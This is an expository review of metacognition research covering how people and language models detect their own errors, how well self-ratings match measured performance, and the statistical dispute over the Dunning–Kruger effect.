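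Within one person, the two signals usually share some of their noise. The more they share, the less the second signal helps to catch errors, and if the signals are identical, confidence again cannot fall below 50%. In simulations, Fleming and Daw held performance constant and increased the correlation between the signals. The simulated observer then detected fewer errors, although the confidence signal was as precise as before. When the confidence signal was more precise than the signal behind the choice, metacognitive efficiency often exceeded 1.

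The model also predicts that people should judge a choice more accurately after making it, because the choice carries information about the signal that produced it. Siedlecka and colleagues had tested something similar by asking people whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when people gave them after deciding rather than before. This fits the prediction, though deciding first may also have given people more time to think about the word. The model further predicts lower confidence after a decision, and confidence was lower in the experiment, but not significantly.

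Some evidence that looks like self-monitoring cannot distinguish between these accounts. As the signal gets stronger, people usually become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. Fleming and Daw show that an observer with a single signal also produces this pattern. They leave open whether the second signal runs in parallel with the first, arrives later or is a noisy copy of it. This flexibility lets the model explain many findings but makes it harder to refute.

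### How many errors people catch

Speakers constantly monitor what they say. Levelt's *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983) analysed 959 spontaneous repairs and found that speakers stop promptly once they detect a problem, though they tend to finish a word that is itself correct. They then hesitate, often with an editing term such as "uh" or "no", before making the repair. In Nooteboom and Quené's *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* (2019), people reciting tongue twisters often began their repairs immediately after interrupting themselves. Like Rabbitt's participants, these speakers seem to have had the correct response ready when they stopped.

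Estimating how often speakers detect their own errors requires a collection of errors, not just of repairs, because speakers leave some errors uncorrected. In a 1980 analysis of an older collection of slips of the tongue, Nooteboom found that speakers had corrected nearly two-thirds of them. They probably detected a larger share, because the uncorrected slips include some that they noticed but did not bother to repair.

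People catch fewer errors in harder work. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, gave people two statistics problems. Some thought aloud, and some were told to check each step before going on. Participants detected 25 of their 56 errors (45%) while solving the problems, and eliminated nine in response to the checking instructions. About half of the detected errors were computational. Participants most often noticed an error because a calculation produced an extreme value. A wrong method that gives a plausible number provides no such warning, which may be why people find mistakes harder to detect than slips.

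In a 1999 experiment, the information systems researcher Raymond Panko asked students to inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted errors. Working alone, they found 63%, and in groups of three they found 83%. If each of three people had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 95%. The shortfall suggests that students tended to miss the same errors, or that the groups left out some of the errors their members had found. The students were looking for someone else's errors and knew that there were some to find, so these rates don't estimate how often people notice their own errors unprompted.

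### One's own errors and other people's

Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge an argument differently when they think it is someone else's. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Of those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right ones, so harshness towards strangers does not fully explain the rejections.

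The result shows that people can often find faults in their own reasoning but look less hard for them when they know the reasoning is theirs. However, the percentages exclude participants who recognised their own argument, and those people may have thought about it more carefully in the first place.

Daneman and Stainton reported in 1993 that students missed more errors when proofreading their own essays than when proofreading unfamiliar essays by others. A writer knows what each sentence is supposed to say and may read that instead of the words on the page. Fleming and Daw's model offers an explanation for this too, because a second reader has evidence that overlaps less with the writer's and so is less likely to repeat the writer's error. But she must also know the subject well enough to judge the text.

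### Language models that are told to check

A language model may be able to find an error when told to check its answer, but never check unless told. Early research mostly tested whether models could find and correct errors when told to check. In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review and improve their answers, without revealing whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. Some earlier studies had reported better results, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model had help with detecting errors that would not be available in ordinary use.

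These models are long out of date, but the result shows why false alarms matter. Asking a model to look for problems suggests that some exist, and if it responds by changing right answers, it can introduce more errors than it fixes. Tyen and colleagues found that models had trouble locating an error in a chain of reasoning but could often correct it if told where it was. Their result separates locating an error from correcting it, two of the steps that an overall accuracy score combines.

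### The same error in the model's reply or the user's message

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct errors without being told to check. The main test covered 14 open models that had no special training in step-by-step reasoning. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, if the question was what 1 + 1 is, the error might be "The answer is 3."

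The errors came in three sets. One had 286 trivial questions like this one, and another had 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 had written into the solutions. The third had 448 problems with genuine errors from solutions that models had written. Tsui measured how much less often a model reached the right answer when the error was in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

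A value of 0% means that the position of the error made no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovered from an error in its own reply. The average was 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%, so closed models showed the pattern too.

A model that corrects an error in the user's message must know enough to correct it, so lack of knowledge cannot explain why it corrects the same error less often in its own reply. The error's position in the conversation may be a simpler explanation than reluctance to criticise its own work. The model has to write a new reply to a user's wrong answer and can solve the problem from the beginning. If the wrong answer is already in its own reply, it may stop there because it has apparently answered the question. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where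 it appears.

The models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum estimate of the share that a model had the knowledge to catch. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because presenting the errors as the user's still did not bring it out.

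This second test matches Trouche and colleagues' experiment more closely, because in both cases the judge had produced the material. But the percentages are not comparable, because participants rejected arguments for right answers as well as wrong ones, while the models had to correctly answer items they had previously got wrong. To compare people and models fairly, an experimenter would give both the same problems, present their own answers as someone else's, and record how often each rejected right answers and how often each rejected wrong ones.

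### Learning to write "Wait"

Tsui traced much of the blind spot to post-training. The data for ordinary models consisted mainly of polished answers, and a typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets of examples written by reasoning models, a typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of this kind, fewer than 2% of them about mathematics, and its blind spot shrank by 76%, even on mathematical problems. This suggests that the training taught a general habit of rechecking answers rather than the mathematics needed to correct them.

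Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no further training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Speakers usually use an editing term after they detect an error, but here the experimenter supplied the word and the correction followed. If "Wait" can produce a correction this way, its appearance in a model's reasoning is not good evidence that the model had already detected an error. The added word is also a hint, so the result does not show that models detect errors unprompted. Every item contained an error, so the test could not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as Huang and colleagues' instructions had done.

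Tsui also examined the internal activity of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found that it differed in a consistent direction between the two conditions. Shifting the activity towards its state when the error came from the user generally led to more corrections, whereas a random shift mostly had little effect. "Wait" barely moved activity in this direction, which suggests that it works in some other way. Neither result shows that the models contain a separate error signal like the one in Fleming and Daw's model.

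### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason step by step had a blind spot that was small and sometimes negative, meaning they did better when the error was in their own reply. The table gives the average accuracy Tsui reported over the three sets after an error in the model's reply.

| Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Ordinary | Ordinary with "Wait" | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
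| phi-4 | phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The two Qwen3 models are especially informative because each can run with reasoning on or off. Qwen3-32B could correct most errors with reasoning on but recovered from very few with reasoning off, even though it had the necessary ability in both modes.

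Reasoning models keep working after writing a first answer, so they can gain further evidence, as people do when late information changes their minds. They may find an error by solving the problem again. The reasoning models in Moran and Whiting's study similarly solved problems when they were supposed to judge whether they could. People also check sums by redoing them, but the rapid corrections in Rabbitt's experiments needed no deliberate check.

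Redoing the work helps less when the second attempt rests on the same false belief as the first. Liu and colleagues cite research by Lu and others in which reasoning models stated falsehoods with high confidence, and reflecting on their answers sometimes reinforced the error. In Reason's terms, such an error is more like a mistake than a slip, and the model needs outside evidence, such as a reliable document, to correct it.

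Tsui suggests that passing one model's output to another could reduce the blind spot, because the second model would receive any error as if it came from outside. However, models caught their own genuine errors at a low rate when the errors were presented this way, which suggests that a second copy of the same model would add little. A different model might catch more if it knows the subject and does not tend to make the same errors.

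## How well self-ratings of skill match measured performance

An accountant can catch a mistake in one calculation without knowing how good she is at accounting overall. Career advisers ask for this broader judgment when they have clients rate their own abilities. Each person gives only one such rating, so researchers collect ratings from many people and check whether those who rate themselves higher also score higher on a test. They usually report the correlation, r, which is 1 when ratings and scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

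### The average correlation

In 1982, Mabe and West published an early meta-analysis that pooled 267 correlations between self-ratings and measured performance from 55 studies. It covered 12 kinds of ability, including intelligence, athletic skill and managerial skill. The mean correlation was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single study could easily find almost no relationship or one nearly twice as strong as the average.

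Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, pooled 154 correlations between self-rated and measured intelligence or narrower mental abilities, from 41 studies. The mean was 0.33, close to the 0.34 that Mabe and West had found for intelligence from only 12 correlations. Individual correlations ranged from −0.25, found in one group of 13 people and another of 40, to 0.85, found in a group of 42 women. Small samples don't explain all of this variation, because Freund and Kasten's estimates imply that, after allowing for chance, the true correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

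Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged 22 meta-analyses, including both of these, and again got a correlation of 0.29. The lowest of the 22 averages was 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions, and the highest was 0.63, for competence in a language. None of the others exceeded 0.39. The language result may be too high, since *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a correlation of 0.47 with over 68,500 participants, compared with about 2,500 for the earlier result.

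Like gamma, a correlation stays the same if everyone adds 20 points to their estimate, so it doesn't show whether people rate themselves too highly. In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (2022), Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues asked 281 people, mostly university students, to estimate their IQ. Their average estimate was 109, above the population average of 100, but they also scored well above average on the tests, so they were not overestimating themselves. A correlation also doesn't show whether low scorers misjudge themselves more than high scorers do.

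### What 0.33 means for one person

IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If we know nothing about a woman, our best guess is that her IQ is 100, and the typical error of such guesses is 15 points. If we also know how she rates herself, the typical error becomes

15 × √(1 − r²) = 15 × √(1 − 0.33²) ≈ 14.2 points

If a woman rates herself one standard deviation above the average self-rating, our best guess for her IQ rises to only 105, and there is about a two-in-three chance that her score lies between 91 and 119. Knowing her self-rating reduces the error in our guess by less than one point. Of two people chosen at random, the one with the higher self-rating will have the higher score about 61% of the time, assuming ratings and scores are normally distributed.

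Freund and Kasten calculate that a good intelligence test, with a reliability of 0.90, has a typical error of 4.7 points, about a third of the error from using self-ratings. Even if self-ratings correlated with test scores at 0.80, the typical error would be 9 points. Few psychological measures predict anything that well. They note that intelligence tests, which employers value for predicting job performance, correlate with it at about 0.51 after corrections for measurement error and restricted samples. Self-ratings are too imprecise to replace a test, but they can still be useful for comparing large groups.

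### Conditions that raise the correlation

Some of the 22 meta-analyses reported separate averages for different kinds of question or task. The table shows Zell and Krizan's comparisons.

| Condition | Correlation | Alternative | Correlation | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question | 0.28 | General question | 0.18 | 7 |
| Objective test | 0.30 | Subjective evaluation | 0.22 | 4 of each |
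| Familiar task | 0.32 | Unfamiliar task | 0.26 | 2 |
| Simple task | 0.32 | Complex task | 0.20 | 2 |
| Rating after the task | 0.29 | Rating before the task | 0.27 | 4 |

The most broadly supported finding is that people rate themselves more accurately when asked about specific skills. A basketball player can judge her free throws more easily than her "athletic ability", which she may define by the sports she is good at. Similarly, *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance* (2014) found that people's ratings of their creativity on particular tasks correlated with their performance on those tasks, but their belief in their general creativity did not. That general belief did correlate with their past creative achievements, so people may have reasonably based it on those achievements rather than on their skill at the tasks tested.

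The advantage of objective tests is less certain. One of the four meta-analyses in that row must be the language one, since no other had an average of 0.63. The other three average about 0.19, which is lower than the figure for subjective evaluations. Zell and Krizan did not test any of these differences for statistical significance, and some of the meta-analyses shared data.

Freund and Kasten estimated the effects of several conditions together. Their baseline was a correlation of 0.26 for general intelligence, when people rated themselves before taking a test on a scale with labels such as "low" and "high". The correlation rose by 0.09 if people were asked to compare themselves with others, or by 0.14 if they were given a specific comparison group. Rating numerical ability rather than general intelligence added 0.16, while rating less familiar abilities, such as processing speed, subtracted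 0.10. For numerical ability with a specific comparison group, the estimates add up to a correlation of 0.56, which still leaves a typical error of about 12 IQ points.

It is uncertain whether people rate themselves more accurately when a scale asks them to compare themselves with others. When Freund and Kasten tested all the types of scale together, the differences narrowly missed significance. Hofer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between direct IQ estimates, which asked people to compare themselves with the general population, and a questionnaire they classed as having no social comparison. However, one of the questionnaire's items began "Compared to others", so the contrast between the two methods was weak.

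Mabe and West also expected self-ratings to be more accurate under certain conditions, including when people were guaranteed anonymity, had practice at rating themselves, or knew that the researcher would check their ratings against a test. They had too few studies of intelligence to test whether these conditions made ratings of it more accurate.

### When the test lowers the correlation

A low correlation can also come from the criterion. If a test measures an ability imprecisely, even people who know themselves perfectly will appear to misjudge it. The standard formula is

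observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the test)

Hofer and colleagues found that agreement between people's estimated and measured IQ was 0.10 for verbal ability and 0.40 for numerical ability (1 would be perfect agreement). Their verbal test was less reliable than their numerical test (0.65 versus 0.86), but this difference is too small to explain the gap. If the true correlation were 0.40 for both abilities and the ratings contained no random error, we would observe correlations of 0.32 for verbal ability and 0.37 for numerical ability.

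Ten of the meta-analyses in Zell and Krizan's synthesis reported average correlations between self-ratings and measured performance with and without a correction for measurement error. The correction raised the mean correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, so measurement error explains some of the weakness of the relationship, but not most of it.

Supervisors' ratings are a more doubtful measure of performance than a test. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* found a correlation of 0.22 between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings, or 0.34 after the usual correction for random error. When the two disagree, the supervisor may be wrong, and the correction doesn't remove consistent bias.

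The performance measure may also cover something different from what people had in mind when they rated themselves. In a 1991 review of self-assessment in the health professions, described by Ward and colleagues, correlations for factual knowledge ranged from 0.02 to 0.65, but none of the six studies in which people judged their performance over a long period found a correlation above 0.32. If a trainee rates her manner with patients and an examiner rates her diagnoses, their ratings can differ even if both are right.

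### How people form an overall estimate

The table shows that people rate themselves almost no more accurately after taking a test than before it. In Freund and Kasten's analysis, taking the test first raised the correlation by only 0.05, which was not significant. Participants in such studies usually rate themselves before they learn their results, so they have to estimate their performance from how the test felt.

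Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, studied how people estimate their overall performance on a task. Participants alternated between two versions of a simple visual task, which could differ in difficulty and in whether participants learned if each answer was right. At the end of a block, they chose the version they thought they had done better on, knowing that their performance on it would determine a bonus. They also rated how well they had done on each version.

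Participants gave higher overall estimates of their performance on easier versions of the task, even without feedback, so they had some sense of how they were doing. But they gave lower estimates for versions without feedback than for versions with it, although they performed equally well on both. In a further experiment, participants rated their confidence in individual answers when they received no feedback, and these ratings helped predict their overall estimates even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and response speed. This suggests that people base their overall estimates partly on their confidence in individual answers.

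A man who gets 80% of his answers right can work out his approximate score if he sees each result. If he doesn't see the results and his average confidence is 70%, he may conclude that he got 70% right, but he may still be good at telling his right answers from his wrong ones. A woman who has taken many similar tests may predict her score accurately without being able to say which answers were wrong.

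People's overall view of their ability can also affect how they judge their individual answers. Zell and Krizan cite experiments in which people with a low opinion of their ability found a task harder than people with a high opinion did, although both groups performed equally well. People who misjudge their ability may therefore take the experience of the test as confirming their view. This could be one reason ratings made after a test are hardly more accurate than ratings made before it.

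### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People find it especially hard to judge whether a tool makes them faster, because someone who has done a job with the tool doesn't see how long the same job would have taken without it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such judgments with measured times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

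The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for several years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

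| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but it had made them 19% slower. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts what they believed. Their estimate barely changed after they did the tasks. They could see how long each task took with AI, but not how long it would have taken without it. They may also have mistaken easier work for faster work, since they spent less time writing code themselves and more time waiting for the AI and checking its output.

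Experts who were asked to forecast the result made the same error. Those in economics expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and those in machine learning expected 38%. The developers' forecast was closer to the truth than either, so their mistake may have come largely from a widely shared belief about AI tools rather than from their views of themselves.

METR cautioned that the slowdown might not apply to other developers, less familiar projects or later tools. In February 2026 it reported early results from a follow-up study begun in August 2025. With AI, developers from the original study were an estimated 18% faster (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (interval: 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others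 withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The 2025 slowdown is therefore not a reliable indication of how current tools affect speed, but the developers in that study clearly misjudged their own productivity, even after hours of direct experience.

### Language models' estimates of their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Each model then attempted the task in a separate prompt. Step-by-step reasoning was switched off so that no model could solve the task before giving its estimate, which the reasoning models in Moran and Whiting's study had done.

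Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they could not. More capable models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude family showed a trend towards its more capable models being less overconfident and better at making this distinction, though most Claude models were worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

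These results are not directly comparable with a human correlation of 0.29, which is calculated across people. Barkan and colleagues compared one model's estimates across tasks. To match the human studies, an experimenter would ask many models to rate their programming skill and correlate those ratings with the models' scores.

Question wording may matter for models, as it does for people. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that having models consider effort and ability before starting a task gave more reliable signals of whether they would succeed.

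In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from earlier attempts. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it gained $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one, and it learned the result before the next offer. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would make an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

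GPT-4.1 stayed about as overconfident after seeing the results, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and became much more selective, accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. But no model's average estimate fell to 50%, even after it had failed about half the time.

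The models that made more money had become only slightly better, if at all, at telling which tasks they could solve. Being more selective let them profit from the ability they already had to tell these tasks apart. For example, a model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds on 60% of those makes an average of 10 cents per contract offered, compared with nothing if it had accepted them all. In Nelson and Narens's terms, experience improved control more than monitoring. The models' choices were broadly rational given their own estimates, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were overconfident.

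In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on software repairs that required many steps, and after each step they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the work progressed, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing than after the first step. Models that could reason step by step did no better than the others. As with the developers, doing the work did not reliably correct the estimates, although the developers were estimating how much time a tool had saved rather than their chance of success.

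## The Dunning–Kruger effect and the dispute over it

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the least skilled people make the largest errors in rating their own performance, and that their lack of skill is the reason. Recognising a grammatical mistake, for example, takes much the same knowledge as avoiding one. People without that knowledge make mistakes and also fail to notice them, which Kruger and Dunning called a dual burden. Psychologists now call the overestimation by low scorers the Dunning–Kruger effect, and they still disagree about how much of it comes from poor self-knowledge and how much from the way researchers analyse the scores.

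### Four studies of students

All the participants were undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students then estimated their own ability to recognise what is funny as a percentile, where 50 is average. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th.

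Comedians disagree about which jokes are funny, so the other three studies used tests with right answers. Students took a 20-question logic test, a 20-question grammar test or a set of ten card problems. They then estimated how many questions they had got right and how their score ranked among their classmates'.

| Test (students) | Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Right answers | Estimated right answers |
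|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (45) | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (84) | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card problems (140) | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

The top quarter ranked themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning thought these students had misjudged their classmates rather than themselves, by assuming that others had found the questions equally easy. To test this, they invited the top and bottom quarters from the grammar study back four to six weeks later and had each student mark five other students' tests. The top students then raised their estimates of their own rank, as predicted, but the bottom students did not lower theirs. The bottom students also marked less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.37 between their marks and the true scores, compared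 with 0.66 for the top students.

The card problems were part of a training experiment. In one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. A student who thinks the answer is A and 7 may make the same mistake on all ten problems and feel sure of her answer each time.

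After the test, a random half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own test answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers correctly and cut their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0. Untrained students marked only 3.5 correctly and raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

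This is good evidence that people who learn the right method can recognise their earlier errors. It is weaker evidence of how well unskilled people monitor themselves, because the bottom quarter had almost no right answers to distinguish from the wrong ones. A student who got all ten problems wrong but thinks she got six right must mark six answers incorrectly and four correctly, so her low marking score adds little information beyond her high estimate. Kruger and Dunning also reported that students who marked their answers less accurately overestimated themselves more, even after allowing for their test scores, but among the lowest scorers this largely follows from the arithmetic.

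### Three claims under one name

People use "Dunning–Kruger effect" for three claims that need different evidence. The simplest is that low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. A stronger claim is that low scorers have less insight, meaning they are worse at telling which of their answers are wrong. The strongest is the causal claim that low scorers' lack of skill reduces their insight, which makes them overestimate themselves. The first claim could be true even if the other two were false.

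In all three studies in the table, the bottom quarter had little idea how badly they had done, but they still ranked themselves lower than the top quarter ranked themselves. Kruger and Dunning therefore did not find the popular version of the effect, in which beginners think they are better than experts. The closest they came was on the logic test, where the bottom quarter thought they had got 14.2 questions right and the top quarter thought they had got 14.0.

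Kruger and Dunning also limited their explanation to fields in which knowing what to do is most of the skill. They doubted, for example, that many readers would challenge Michael Jordan at basketball. Similarly, a bad golfer can know a lot about golf and still hit poor shots, which she can see for herself.

### The same pattern without any special deficit

Low scorers can overestimate themselves more even if everyone has equally good insight. Suppose we measure skill in standard deviations from the average, and people place themselves on the same scale according to the formula

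average self-placement = 0.3 × skill + 0.4

The coefficient of 0.3 means that self-placement rises only weakly with skill, in line with the usual correlation between self-ratings and performance. The constant of 0.4 means that people at every skill level have the same upward bias. The bottom quarter have an average skill of about −1.27, so their average self-placement is 0.3 × (−1.27) + 0.4, or about 0.02. This is near the 51st percentile, while their true average is the 12.5th. The top quarter place themselves at 0.78, near the 78th percentile, while their true average is the 87.5th.

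The next table compares the results with and without the 0.4. The percentiles are approximate because they come from each group's average placement rather than from individual placements.

| Quarter | True average percentile | Self-placement without the 0.4 | Self-placement with the 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 35 | 51 |
| Second | 37.5 | 46 | 62 |
| Third | 62.5 | 54 | 69 |
| Top | 87.5 | 65 | 78 |

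Without the 0.4 for self-flattery, the bottom quarter place themselves about 22 points too high and the top quarter about 22 points too low. This is regression to the mean. When two measures are only weakly related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other. Adding self-flattery raises everyone's placement, so the error grows to about 38 points at the bottom and shrinks to about 9 at the top. This closely resembles the results for Kruger and Dunning's card problems, in which the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 53rd percentile and the top quarter at the 79th.

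Luck on the test adds another kind of regression because researchers use the score twice, as in studies of the hard–easy effect. A student of average ability who has a bad day may end up in the bottom quarter, where her reasonable view of her ability will look inflated. Researchers can remove this error by using one set of questions to sort people and another to check their estimates. The formula above would not change, because it describes how people's estimates relate to their true skill.

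### Regression and the early replies

Krueger (a different psychologist from Kruger) and Mueller proposed this combination of regression and self-flattery in 2002. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) report in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that Krueger and Mueller argued it explains the pattern without any differences in people's insight into their own problem-solving.

Kruger and Dunning had already argued in 1999 that regression alone should make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter was wrong by nearly four times as much as the top. But in the example above, the ratio is also about four, because self-flattery makes the errors unequal, so the imbalance is not evidence against Krueger and Mueller. In 2002, Kruger and Dunning replied with a new analysis of their original data and maintained that regression did not adequately explain their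 results. Their training experiment is a better answer, because regression doesn't explain why a ten-minute logic lesson should lower a student's estimate of how she did on a test she has already taken.

In 2006, Burson, Larrick and Klayman generalised the statistical explanation into what McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, call the noise-plus-bias account. People are unsure how well they have done, so their estimates move towards a shared default, which may be too high or too low. To model a task that makes everyone pessimistic, we can change the 0.4 in the formula to −0.4. The top quarter then misjudge themselves the most, although nobody's insight has changed. They place themselves near the 49th percentile, about 38 points too low, while the bottom quarter place themselves near the 22nd, only about 10 points too high.

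McIntosh and colleagues saw a reversal like this in their experiment. On a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 a perfect score, participants scored 77.5 on average but estimated 62.4, and the best performers underestimated themselves by more than the worst performers overestimated themselves. When the same people estimated their rank instead, their average estimate was 58.3, above the true average of 50, and the usual pattern returned. The claim that low scorers misjudge themselves most therefore holds only when people are generally optimistic about the task.

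Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, a group that included Dunning and Kruger, defended the original explanation in 2008. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) reports that the group added studies in more realistic settings and corrected for measurement error in the tests. They concluded that poor insight explained the results better than regression or task difficulty did. Correcting for measurement error removes the effect of luck, so their work supports the claim that less skilled people really overestimate themselves more. It doesn't show that these people have less insight, because estimates that follow skill only weakly would produce the same result on a perfectly reliable test.

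### Looking for a bend in the line

In the worked example, average self-placement rises with skill in a straight line. If less skilled people also had less insight, the line should be flatter at the low end than at the high end, and their estimates should be more scattered around it. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed testing for these two signs, because neither regression to the mean nor general self-flattery should produce them.

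They tried both tests on general intelligence. Hofer and colleagues report that the usual comparison of quarters showed a Dunning–Kruger effect in these data, but the line was essentially straight and the scatter did not vary significantly with intelligence. Among Hofer and colleagues' own participants, the comparison of quarters indicated an effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the newer tests gave some support only for verbal intelligence.

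In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) asked 425 adults in one study and 317 in another to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick. Participants rated their creativity before and after the task, both in absolute terms and compared with others, and slightly underestimated themselves on most of these measures. Comparing participants by quarter of performance still showed a Dunning–Kruger effect every time, but the newer tests did not consistently support one. Since participants overestimated themselves little, if at all, regression to the mean probably produced much of the pattern.

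The newer tests have weaknesses too. The test for scatter can show that low scorers make larger errors, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate themselves. A bigger problem is that a sample of a few hundred people may be too small to reveal a slight bend in the line.

Jansen and colleagues recruited far more participants, 3,515 for a grammar test and 3,543 for a logic test, both given online with close copies of Kruger and Dunning's questions. They then compared two versions of a model in which people reason sensibly about their scores. Each person starts with an expectation about their ability, judges whether each of their answers was right, and uses Bayes' rule to combine these judgments with that expectation. The model also has an error rate, the chance of misjudging whether an answer was right. At 0 the judgments are perfect, and at 0.5 they are no better than chance. The higher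 the error rate, the closer a person's estimate stays to their initial expectation.

Even with an error rate of 0, simulated low scorers overestimated themselves and simulated high scorers underestimated themselves, because their initial expectations still influenced their estimates. Low scorers may therefore overestimate themselves by reasoning sensibly from limited evidence.

To test for differences in insight, Jansen and colleagues compared a version with one error rate for everyone with a version in which the rate falls as the score rises:

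error rate = a − b × share of questions answered correctly

For grammar, the best-fitting error rate was 0.45 − 0.1 × the share of right answers, so it fell from 45% for someone with no right answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it fell from 50% to 35%. On both tests, letting the error rate vary with score fitted the data significantly better than using one rate for everyone, which supports the claim that low scorers have less insight.

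The difference was statistically clear but small. Letting the error rate vary reduced the model's total squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Much of the remaining error is individual variation that no curve could capture. Jansen and colleagues' simulations suggest that a smaller study could easily miss the difference. Even with 4,000 simulated participants, the version with a varying error rate fit better only 85% of the time for grammar and 82% for logic. The straight lines that other researchers found in samples of a few hundred are therefore weak evidence against a slight bend.

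Guessing could also cause some of the bend. Each of the 20 questions had five options, so someone who guesses on all of them will get about four right. Whether she gets two or six is luck, and she can't know which, so estimates should hardly rise with scores in this range. The model allows for guessing but may not remove this effect completely, because it measures skill by the observed score.

### The ends of the scale

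Magnus and Peresetsky offer a different statistical explanation. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has little room to overestimate their score and plenty of room to underestimate it. The opposite is true for a student who usually scores near 0.

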